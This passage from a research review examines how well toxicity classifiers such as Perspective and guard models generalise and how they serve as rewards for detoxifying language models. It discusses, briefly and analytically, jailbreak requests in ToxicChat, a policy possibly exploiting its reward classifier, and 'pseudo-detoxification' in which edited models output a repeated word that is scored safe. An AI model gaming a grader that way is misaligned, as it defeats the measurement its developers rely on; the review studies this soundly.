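| RoBERTa | 0.872 | 0.738 | 0.873 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.894 | 0.851 | 0.911 | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.928 | 0.861 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.658 |

After training on Measuring Hate Speech, BERT put 13% of pairs in the wrong order on that corpus and 26% on other corpora. The larger language models lost almost no accuracy on the other corpora. But Mistral 24B, which transferred best from Measuring Hate Speech, did worse than BERT after training on HateXplain, so larger models do not always generalise better. The free classifiers that many detoxification experiments use, such as Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, belong to the same older family as BERT.

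### Unfamiliar text or a different definition?

A classifier can fail on a new corpus because the writing is unfamiliar or because the annotators used different criteria. It is usually hard to tell which. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) notes that most evaluation datasets use the terms "toxicity", "abusive language" and "hate speech" almost interchangeably. Researchers often merge these labels into one class to make corpora comparable, but *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) warns that this may inflate apparent recall on some corpora.

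Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, came closest to separating the two causes. They trained BERT on Jigsaw's 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from two other corpora. The overall macro-F1 was high, at 0.90, but the classifier caught 94% of the tweets labelled abusive, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and only 26% of the sexist ones. The overall score hides the failures on the other labels because general abuse makes up 72% of the offensive tweets in the test.

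The abusive and hateful tweets came from the same collection, so a change of platform can't explain why the classifier caught so many more of the abusive ones. The labels do differ in meaning, since "abusive" covers strongly rude or hurtful language in general, much like Jigsaw's "toxic", while "hateful" covers hatred or contempt for people because of traits such as religion or sex. Still, Wikipedia's raters would presumably have called many of the hateful tweets toxic. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found that the Wikipedia comments do include attacks on minorities, but too few and too unevenly spread for the classifier to learn them well.

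They also changed the training text while keeping its labels. Using a topic model, they found that 54% of the comments were about Wikipedia's own business, such as editing and deleting articles. Removing the harmless comments on these topics improved accuracy on every group of tweets, but by only one to five points. Tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones, made no difference. Unfamiliar topics therefore explain only a small part of the failure on sexist and racist tweets.

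A difference in definition probably also explains one of Perspective's worst results. Gervais and co-authors, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any cut-off was 0.33, so a badly chosen cut-off can't be the reason. Incivility isn't the same thing as toxicity, and the result is mostly a reason not to use one to measure the other. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that benchmarks labelled for toxicity usually borrow Jigsaw's annotation scheme, so a high score on them shows that Perspective follows the scheme, not that the scheme is right.

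Even Perspective's scores for the same text have changed, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When Pozzobon and co-authors rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic.

### Requests to a chatbot

*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers on requests that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. Four researchers labelled the requests. To save work, they first used Perspective to discard requests scoring below about 0.04, after a trial suggested that this would lose only one toxic request in 48. The final dataset has 10,166 requests, 7.1% of them toxic. Some of the toxic requests are *jailbreaks*, seemingly harmless requests written to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text.

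Lin and colleagues ran existing classifiers on half of ToxicChat. They also trained the same small model, RoBERTa, on several older corpora and on the other half of ToxicChat. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, cut-off 0.7 | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
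| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw data | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RoBERTa trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on six older corpora | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Perspective missed 97% of the toxic requests. The last row shows that a small model can do the task, since training on about 5,000 examples similar to the test data was enough to reach an F1 of 72. Training on six older corpora combined worked less well than training on RealToxicityPrompts alone, so more variety didn't make up for the training text being unlike the test data.

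Differences in definition also contribute to Perspective's poor result. Perspective defines toxicity in terms of rude comments, and a polite request for a racist joke asks for toxic content without being rude. The F1 of 5.3 makes Perspective look worse than it would be as a reward, because it ranked toxic requests above most harmless ones but rarely scored them above 0.7. The discarding rule worked because about 60% of all requests scored below 0.04, but almost none of the toxic ones did.

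OpenAI had the same difficulty when it built its moderation service. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that models trained directly on public datasets performed poorly on the company's own traffic. They suspect this was because the text differed. Users' inputs were usually much longer and often included worked examples for the language model to imitate, while public datasets mostly hold short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter. Public data helped OpenAI build the first version, but adding it once the company had enough labelled traffic of its own could make the classifier worse.

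Their work also shows that such failures are hard to measure when the content is rare. Hateful content involving threats made up 0.017% of the prompts they sampled, or about one in 6,000, so a random test set would need to be very large to contain enough examples to measure a classifier's performance on it.

### What the errors have in common

Many of the classifiers' errors come from relying on single words. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with ratings from a large survey and looked at the 200 comments with the widest gaps, 100 that Perspective overrated and 100 that it underrated. Of the overrated comments, 82% contained profanity that the raters didn't mind, such as "Holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Of the underrated comments, 39% attacked women, minorities or LGBTQ+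 people, and 9% threatened violence or rape.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's classifier also tended to flag profane tweets whether or not they were offensive. Among the tweets that their topic model had grouped under profanity, it caught at least 99% of those with each offensive label (abusive, hateful, sexist or racist), but it also flagged 74% of the harmless ones.

*Implicit hate* is hard for such a classifier to detect because the reader has to supply the meaning, often from knowledge about the group under attack. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses it. Code words are a related problem. Yin and Zubiaga mention that hostile communities have used ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana" in place of slurs. A classifier can't have learned a code word that came into use after its training, and blocking the word outright would also flag its ordinary uses.

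*Counterspeech* and *reclaimed slurs* cause false alarms for the opposite reason. Someone who argues against a hateful remark may repeat its vocabulary, and members of a group may use a slur for themselves with affection. Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it or what it replies to. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective treated both kinds of text as abuse.

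*Identity terms* alone can raise a toxicity score. In Jigsaw's early tests, its classifier rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. In another case, 17 of the 21 training examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, and Markov and colleagues think the model may have learned to flag the phrase itself. After they added 69,000 synthetic sentences that paired insulting descriptions with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 would be perfect.

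Like academic classifiers, Perspective also scores African-American English as more toxic than it should. Hartmann and colleagues add that nobody outside Jigsaw can find the cause of Perspective's bias, because the company never documented who its raters were.

Researchers have built test sets for these errors. *HateCheck*, from 2021, consists of short constructed sentences, including negated hate, counterspeech and sentences that differ only in the group they name. *ToxiGen*, from 2022, contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many without slurs. In Girón and colleagues' tests, BERT, RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.60 on HateCheck after training on HateXplain, while Gemma 3 27B reached 0.95. High scores on HateCheck may overstate performance on real content, because constructed sentences are clearer than most real ones and newer language models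 may have seen the public test cases during pretraining.

### Other languages

Hartmann and colleagues cite an insult that Perspective scored at 0.97 in English but only 0.10 in Hindi. Perspective does, however, rate German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, tested how well hate speech classifiers transfer between 14 languages. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on hate speech data in each language and ran every copy on all 14 test sets. When the training and test languages were the same, macro-F1 ranged from 75 to 96. The English classifier scored 96 on English, 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. The Bengali classifier scored 42 on German, and the Chinese classifier scored 38 on Arabic. Those two test sets are half hateful, so random guessing would score about 50, and giving every text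 the same label would score 33.

Similarity between the languages predicted transfer better than the other factors measured, but didn't fully explain it. The datasets also come from different platforms and years. Training one classifier on all 14 languages improved performance by 2 points in English but reduced it by 16 points each in Persian and Malay, so a multilingual classifier can improve in the languages with the most data while getting worse in others.

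### Guard models and unfamiliar harms

Guard models cover more than toxicity, and every developer has its own list of harms. *TRACE* (2026) lists the Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard families as not supporting user-defined categories, while some newer models do. But Hartmann and colleagues note that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a prompt, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition.

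Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe a test for guard models that the games platform Roblox built from its own rules. Staff tried to provoke bad answers, and policy experts labelled the resulting 2,872 pairs of prompts and responses. They argue that guard models tied to a fixed list of harms adapt poorly when the definitions change.

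A difference in definitions could lower a guard model's score on the test. Of the 892 violations, 245 concern sensitive real-world events, political figures or attempts to direct users off the platform, which other developers may not consider harmful. If a guard model only had to label content safe or unsafe, and missed all 245 but made no other mistake, its F1 would be about 84%.

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model that takes a definition of what to detect as part of its input. The user supplies a text and a question, such as whether the text promotes violence, and the model returns the probability of "yes" as opposed to "no". It reached an F1 of 91.3% on 52 narrow categories that its developers drew up separately from the training categories.

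This result is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence of generalisation to new definitions than to new kinds of text. Language models wrote the test examples in much the same way as 4.4 million of the training examples, by rewriting a harmless text to fit one category but not a neighbouring one. Some test categories, such as physical violence, are also familiar harms. The classifier's average F1 was lower on existing text safety benchmarks, at 84.9%.

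### People disagree about what is toxic

Classifiers are trained to predict human judgements of toxicity, and Kumar and colleagues' survey shows how much those judgements vary. The researchers asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, which came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

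All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. That figure somewhat overstates their disagreement, because even a difference between "slightly" and "moderately" toxic counts, and because the researchers picked more comments from the score ranges where a pilot study had found raters divided. But even among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", the raters were unanimous on only 28%.

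Some of the disagreement about what is toxic is related to people's identities, beliefs and experiences. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who hadn't. They were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it wasn't important. People who had seen others targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had got used to such content.

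Perspective's scores matched these participants' judgements poorly. Even among comments it scored above 0.9, the median rater found only 51% at least moderately toxic. Kumar and colleagues also used the scores to predict which comments each participant wanted to see. Average accuracy was 37% with a common cut-off and 68% with a separate cut-off for each participant, though some of that gain is probably overfitting, since each cut-off was fitted to just 20 ratings. A policy trained on a single score learns one standard for all readers and can't adapt to each of them in this way.

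### Which errors would matter most in a reward?

Open abuse is the smallest concern because classifiers recognise it across corpora, so training should remove it reliably. Missed jailbreaks also matter little when the reward model scores only the policy's outputs, because users write the jailbreaks.

Classifier errors on foreign-language text and unusual spellings could have large effects, but only if the policy already produces such text. Kumar and colleagues found that Perspective scored "nofuckingbody" 0.21 and the same phrase with spaces 0.93. With a reward of $1-T(y)$ and $\beta=0.1$, that difference multiplies the odds of the policy writing the joined spelling rather than the spaced one by about 1,300. For the Hindi insult, the factor is about 6,000.

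Text length is a more practical problem. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective reads only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. The 48-token continuations in Wu and colleagues' experiment normally end well before that, but in a longer chatbot answer, an insult after the limit wouldn't lower the policy's reward.

The most damaging false alarms would be those on identity terms and dialect. The developer may want a policy that avoids swearing, but a policy that learns to avoid mentioning gay people, or stops writing in African-American English, has become worse.

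The most serious misses are fluent, veiled attacks on groups of people. A language model trained on web text can write these without unusual spelling or a change of language, and word-based classifiers recognise them least well. As in the worked example of the previous section, the dangerous ones score lower than ordinary harmless text. F1 doesn't distinguish them from other misses, because it treats all scores below the cut-off alike. AUC is more informative because it compares toxic texts with harmless ones directly, but it averages over all the toxic texts, including the obvious abuse that every classifier catches. To measure the risk, a developer would have to collect veiled attacks and check how many score below typical harmless text.

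## Do people and classifiers still agree once a model's output has been made less toxic?

When researchers make a language model less toxic by a classifier's measure, people usually find its outputs less toxic on average too. People and the classifier agree much less about the few outputs that still score high, most of which can be false alarms. Much of this disagreement is to be expected, because once toxic text is rare, a classifier with the same error rates as before will flag mostly harmless text.

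### The DeepMind study

In the best-known test, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) compared human ratings with Perspective's scores before and after detoxification. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three ways of making it less toxic, separately and together.

The first method deleted training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The second method filtered the outputs. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and a BERT classifier fine-tuned on Civil Comments scored them. The first continuation to score below 0.01 became the output, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. The third method, PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), adjusted the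 model's internal activations as it wrote, in the direction that a small toxicity classifier scored as less toxic.

The study is relevant to reinforcement learning because people judged machine-written text and because output filtering, like a reward, favours low-scoring text. It did not use reinforcement learning itself, since the researchers never updated a model on scores of its own outputs. Filtering also favours low-scoring text far less strongly. Picking one of four samples can make an output at most four times as likely as before, while a reward of $1-T(y)$ with $\beta=0.1$ can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of up to 22,000.

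Welbl and colleagues collected human ratings for 300 continuations of RealToxicityPrompts openings from each version of the model. High scores had become so rare that a random sample would have contained almost none, so they drew 30% of the texts from those whose prompt and continuation together scored at least 0.5, and corrected for this when computing averages. For each continuation, at least three raters from a pool of 49 judged whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt, using Perspective's answer categories. A text's human score was the share of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", excluding the "not sure" answers, which made up about 1% of the total.

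Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.48 over all versions, about the same as for Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments. Some of the disagreement arose because the instructions didn't settle whether neutral reports of war crimes, sarcasm, and rudeness towards Nazis counted as toxic.

### Averages fell together, but high scores became unreliable

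Average human ratings fell along with average Perspective scores, and people mostly agreed with Perspective about which versions were less toxic. Any toxicity the classifiers missed was therefore not enough to cancel the improvement. But the study could not have detected a small group of toxic texts that the classifiers missed. Nearly all outputs of the strongly detoxified versions get low Perspective scores, so their average human rating depends mainly on the 105 or so texts per version from the lowest quarter of the Perspective scale. Even if raters had found none of those texts toxic, the true share of toxic texts among such low-scoring outputs could have been almost 3%.

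Welbl and colleagues found that, among continuations Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap widened as the interventions got stronger. After the strongest interventions, people judged most of these high-scoring texts non-toxic, including a description of a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95). The version that combined all three methods produced only three texts in this range, too few to draw much from its result.

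False alarms often mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unmodified model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that Perspective flagged (scored above 0.5). After the strictest data filtering, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged outputs. Filtering therefore left flagged outputs with the word about ten times as common, relative to those without it, as before. But one of the researchers read 50 flagged outputs that mention gay people and judged only 32% to be harmless, with 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

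Rank correlations between human and classifier scores show a less clear pattern. The probability of toxicity in this table is based on Perspective scores for 25 continuations of each toxic prompt.

| Version | Probability of toxicity | Correlation of people with Perspective | Correlation of people with BERT filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
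| Output filter | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Data and output filters | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The table shows no sign that using the BERT filter to select among four samples damaged the filter. If it had, the filter should have agreed least with people on the outputs it had selected. With output filtering alone, its correlation with human ratings was 0.62, slightly higher than on the unmodified model, while Perspective's fell from 0.49 to 0.35. With 300 texts per version, differences of a few hundredths are noise.

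### The effect of rarer toxic text

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 90 of them along with 18 of the 900 harmless outputs, so its precision is 90/108, or 83%. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic outputs in 1,000, the classifier flags 9 of them and about 20 of the 990 harmless ones, and its precision drops to 31%.

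In general, with recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a toxic share of $p$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

Only $p$ changed in the example. The classifier is as good as before and nobody has exploited it, yet more than two thirds of what it flags is harmless. The same arithmetic applies to any range of scores, such as Welbl and colleagues' texts that scored above 0.75.

Overall agreement does not show the change. In the example, the share of outputs the classifier labels correctly rises from 97.2% before detoxification to 97.9% afterwards, because more of the outputs are harmless and harmless text is easy to classify.

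Rank correlation also depends on how common toxic text is. If people's verdicts are yes or no and the classifier has an AUC of $A$, the correlation is

$$\rho=\left(A-\tfrac12\right)\sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}$$

If the AUC stays at 0.95, the correlation falls from 0.47 when 10% of texts are toxic to 0.16 when 1% are. This is close to the drop from 0.49 to 0.17 in the table, but the match is partly luck, because Welbl and colleagues deliberately rated extra high-scoring texts and averaged the human scores over several raters. Rarer toxicity also can't explain why the correlation was back at 0.49 with all three methods combined.

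A more recent experiment shows the effect in practice. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) altered selected weights of the language model Qwen2-7B so that it would refuse harmful requests. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, to label the responses safe or unsafe, and had two people check its labels. On the English test of 100 items, Gemini flagged 84 responses as unsafe before the edits and people flagged 88. After the edits, Gemini flagged 7 and people flagged 3. Gemini and the people agreed 96% of the time in both cases, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that the labels are reliable.

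Those totals imply that all four disagreements before editing were misses and all four afterwards were false alarms. Gemini's precision therefore fell from 100% to 43%, although agreement did not change. It wrongly flagged 0 of 12 safe responses before editing and 4 of 97 afterwards. Because the first sample is so small, both results are consistent with a constant false-alarm rate of about 4%.

### How to tell rarer toxicity from a worse classifier

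When toxic text becomes rarer, a classifier's precision falls, but the rarity doesn't by itself change recall or the false-alarm rate. To test whether the classifier has also become less accurate, a researcher could have people label outputs from before and after detoxification, including low-scoring ones, and compare recall and the false-alarm rate between the two sets. AUC would also work, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of toxic text. A higher false-alarm rate or a lower AUC after detoxification would be evidence that the classifier is less accurate on the new outputs.

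Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, set out the assumptions behind this comparison for researchers who use Perspective to estimate how many social media comments are toxic. One assumption is that the *class-conditional densities* are stable, so toxic and harmless texts each keep the same distribution of scores and only their proportions change. Another is that the *calibration curve* is stable, so a text scoring 0.8 is as likely to be toxic as before. If the proportion of toxic texts changes, both assumptions can't hold for an imperfect classifier. The calibration curve was not stable for Welbl and colleagues' high-scoring texts, but the densities may have been, in which case the classifier was no worse than before.

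A rise in missed toxic text as a share of all outputs would be evidence that the policy is exploiting the classifier. Lower recall would be harder to interpret, because removing easily recognised toxic text is enough to cause it. Welbl and colleagues' most quoted finding is about false alarms, which are the opposite error. A policy wouldn't exploit those, because text with a high toxicity score earns a low reward.

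Researchers sometimes try to correct a classifier's count for its known errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

$$p=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{r-f}$$

In the example after detoxification, the classifier flags 2.88% of outputs, and the formula correctly returns 1%. If the false-alarm rate had risen unnoticed from 2% to 2.5%, the formula would still return 1% from the same 2.88%, but the true toxic share would be only 0.43%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers can reuse error rates from one model on another only if the judge errs equally often on both. That may not be true after detoxification, so the correction needs fresh labels for the detoxified model's outputs.

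A researcher would need more than 1,100 harmless outputs from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a classifier's false-alarm rate had doubled from 2% to 4%. Rating outputs for toxicity is also unpleasant. In Welbl and colleagues' survey of their raters, 62% said the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

Collecting more labels won't settle what counts as toxic. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines ratings where people had to pick one answer even if they found more than one reasonable. Making a small allowance for the other reasonable answers can double the estimated share of toxic outputs. When toxicity is rare, borderline cases can therefore affect the estimate as much as the classifier's errors do.

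### Later human evaluations

Later studies are small but mostly confirm that people notice the improvement. The largest is Apple's *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), which weakened the neurons that responded most selectively to toxic comments in the Jigsaw data. It tested seven language models with 100 prompts each, and five people compared each treated continuation with the original. They judged the treated one less toxic in 35% of comparisons, more toxic in 14% and no different in 51%.

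Suau and colleagues describe this as roughly half the toxicity, but the figures count how often people picked each text as less toxic, not how toxic either text was. Across the seven models, larger reductions in toxicity as measured by a classifier mostly went with larger margins among people. The classifier found the smallest reduction in GPT2-XL, by a factor of 1.3, and people picked that model's treated text as less toxic 28% of the time and the original 23% of the time. For Falcon-7B, where the reduction was by a factor of 2.1, the figures were 44% and 10%. The study reports the GPT2-XL result as statistically significant, but the test only shows that the three possible answers weren't equally common, which the many ties ensure.

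*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead shifted the activations of selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. Two of the researchers rated outputs for 60 prompts from three datasets without knowing which method had produced them. The share rated toxic fell from 24.0% to 18.4%, a relative drop of 23%. The Detoxify classifier's average score on the same datasets fell by a similar 26%. However, the drop in the human ratings amounts to about three outputs out of 60, fewer than the roughly eight on which the two raters disagreed.

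Agreement is weaker for systems that rewrite toxic sentences as harmless ones. *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) found only a weak correlation between automatic and human evaluations of such rewrites, and the automatic measures tended to be less reliable for better systems. Scoring the rewrite together with the original sentence and a reference rewrite may help. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), this matched human toxicity ratings better than scoring the rewrite alone in every language tested except English.

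People and classifiers can also agree that a text is harmless when it is useless. Dong and colleagues found that several of their models, when strongly edited, answered harmful requests by repeating a single word, which their classifier counted as safe. They call this *pseudo-detoxification*. Toxicity ratings can't reveal this, so a human evaluation also has to ask whether the text makes sense. In Suau and colleagues' evaluation, people found the treated continuation less coherent in 32% of comparisons and more coherent in 14%.

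### Text by and about minorities

Detoxification also made language models worse at handling text by and about minorities, which average toxicity ratings don't measure. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods, all based on the Civil Comments data, to GPT-2 medium. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One of the methods, PPLM, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English (the researchers' term for the comparison dialect) and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

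Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the model's perplexity on tweets in African-American English and on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets. At the highest strength of GeDi, a method that steers the model's word choices with a second language model, it was almost 400 times as high.

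Xu and colleagues gave each model the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with GPT-2's. All four detoxification methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower for the African-American English prompts. The detoxified models tended to change the subject, and crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often with African-American English prompts as with White-Aligned ones. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled training data, because annotators often mistake the dialect for abuse and many toxic comments mention the groups they attack. Part of the general loss of quality may come from applying methods trained on news-site comments to tweets.

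Welbl and colleagues found similar problems with data filtering. Their unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups they compared, filtering harmed predictions of text about Hispanic Americans most, although the unmodified model had predicted that text best. Filtering also harmed predictions of African-American English more than predictions of White-Aligned English.

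Perspective's scores misleadingly suggested that the filtered model still responded more toxically to African-American English. The average probability of toxicity was 0.22 for continuations of prompts in that dialect and 0.14 for continuations of White-Aligned prompts. Human raters scored the continuations at 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who relied on Perspective might have filtered even harder to close a gap that the human ratings didn't show.

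Measures of how well a model predicts text can miss this kind of damage too. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, it can't raise the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on a text of $n$ tokens by more than

$$\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

If a filter let through only one in 100 million texts about women, the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.18 per token, about as much as the strictest data filter raised it on the least toxic web pages. The model would almost never write about women, but this would be hard to detect from its loss. One would have to check which subjects and dialects still appear in its outputs.

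## What have experiments with reinforcement learning against toxicity classifiers measured?

Experiments that use toxicity classifiers as rewards have mostly measured how far training can lower a classifier's score and how much it reduces fluency. The score usually falls a lot, and the text stays about as fluent as before. Few of the experiments checked whether the reward classifier still classified the policy's outputs correctly, and none tested it on new kinds of toxic content written by people.

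### Rewarding and grading with the same classifier

In *Quark* (2022), Lu, Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with Perspective as the reward. Quark is an alternative to PPO. In each round, the policy continues prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scores the continuations. The algorithm sorts all the continuations collected so far into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own token. The policy then learns to predict each continuation from its prompt and its group's token, with a KL penalty. In later rounds and at test time, the prompt includes the token of the least toxic group.

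Lu and colleagues trained a second policy with PPO for comparison. They tested the policies on 10,000 non-toxic openings, with 25 continuations each, and on WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts that the policies had not trained on. They scored all the continuations with Perspective.

| | RealToxicityPrompts: expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | WritingPrompts: expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity |
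|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.572 | 0.610 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 0.193 | 0.018 |

The WritingPrompts result shows that the policies learned something that also works outside web text. It doesn't show that Perspective generalises, because changing the prompts doesn't correct the grader's errors. If Perspective misses some kind of insult in a web page, it may well miss the same kind in a story.

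How much PPO and Quark reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts is uncertain. Lu and colleagues took GPT-2's scores from an earlier paper but scored their own policies between January and May 2022, and Perspective may have changed in between, since Jigsaw did not announce every change. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) gives the same figures for PPO and Quark but a GPT-2 baseline of 0.385 instead of 0.527, which makes Quark's reduction in expected maximum toxicity 49% instead of 63%. The lower baseline could come from a different version of Perspective or from different sampling settings. The comparison between Quark and PPO is more reliable because Lu and colleagues ran both.

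Wu and colleagues also used Perspective both to reward GPT-2 large during training and to score its outputs. Averaged over three training runs, the whole-text reward lowered the maximum toxicity score of four continuations from 0.192 to 0.130, and the sentence-level reward lowered it to 0.081. Perplexity, which they measured with the larger GPT-2 XL, was 9.6 before training, 11.8 with the whole-text reward and 9.8 with the sentence-level reward. They didn't ask people to rate the detoxified text.

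### Why the sentence-level reward reached a lower score

Without discounting, the sentence-level reward has the same optimal policy as the whole-text reward. Each sentence's reward is the score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it. These rewards add up to the score of an empty text minus $T(y)$, which differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. The constant cancels out of the formula for the optimal policy, and the KL penalty is the same in both versions. A toxic text that Perspective wrongly scores as non-toxic therefore has the same reward advantage over other texts in both.

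Suppose, with invented scores, that an empty text scores 0.02 and a three-sentence output scores 0.10 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.50 after the third. The sentences get rewards of −0.08, −0.50 and +0.10, which add up to −0.48, or 0.02 − 0.50. The large negative reward identifies the second sentence as the problem. But the third sentence gets a positive reward even though the insult in the second is still there, because adding harmless text lowered the score. The whole-text reward has the same flaw, since it is 0.50 for all three sentences and only 0.40 for stopping after two.

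If training discounts later rewards, the middle scores no longer cancel completely, and a toxic sentence costs the policy less the later it comes.

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score to faster learning, because the sentence-level reward locates the toxic content. If so, the drop from 0.130 to 0.081 measures how much further the policy got towards the same goal. The drop could come from fewer insults or from more text that Perspective underrates, and Perspective's score can't distinguish the two.

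*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) added a reward that changes the training objective. A second language model, the critic, marked toxic passages in the policy's output, and the tokens in those passages received their own rewards in addition to $1-T(y)$. The experiments used either GPT-2 large as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, or Llama 2 7B as both. Perspective scores improved faster with the critic.

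A policy trained only on the critic's marks also scored better on Perspective than one trained only on Perspective's reward. This is useful evidence because the policy's reward didn't come from the classifier that graded it, although the separation may not have been complete, since the method allows the critic's input to include Perspective's reward. Avoiding what a language model marks as toxic evidently lowers Perspective's toxicity score too. The result doesn't show that a policy trained on Perspective would do well on the critic's marks.

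### What people thought of Quark's outputs

Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare Quark's text with that of six other models. Three raters judged each of the 1,200 comparisons, choosing the text that was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable (*Quark*, appendix). On RealToxicityPrompts, raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons between the two, and more toxic in 7%. On WritingPrompts, the figures were 18% and 6%. Human ratings and Perspective scores therefore both indicated that training had made the model less toxic.

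Perspective's scores and the raters' judgements matched less closely when Quark was compared with other detoxified models. DAPT, which is GPT-2 after extra pretraining on non-toxic web text, wrote at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 36% of the RealToxicityPrompts openings, about ten times Quark's 3.5%. Yet raters preferred each model's text in 12% of comparisons. They were also evenly split between Quark and PPO on these prompts, although Lu and colleagues describe Quark as less toxic than every baseline. On WritingPrompts, Quark did have an advantage over both DAPT and PPO.

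The tie with DAPT doesn't prove that Perspective was wrong. If all prompts were equally risky, a 36% chance of at least one toxic text among 25 continuations would mean that under 2% of single continuations were toxic. Raters who saw one continuation from each model would then nearly always be comparing two harmless texts.

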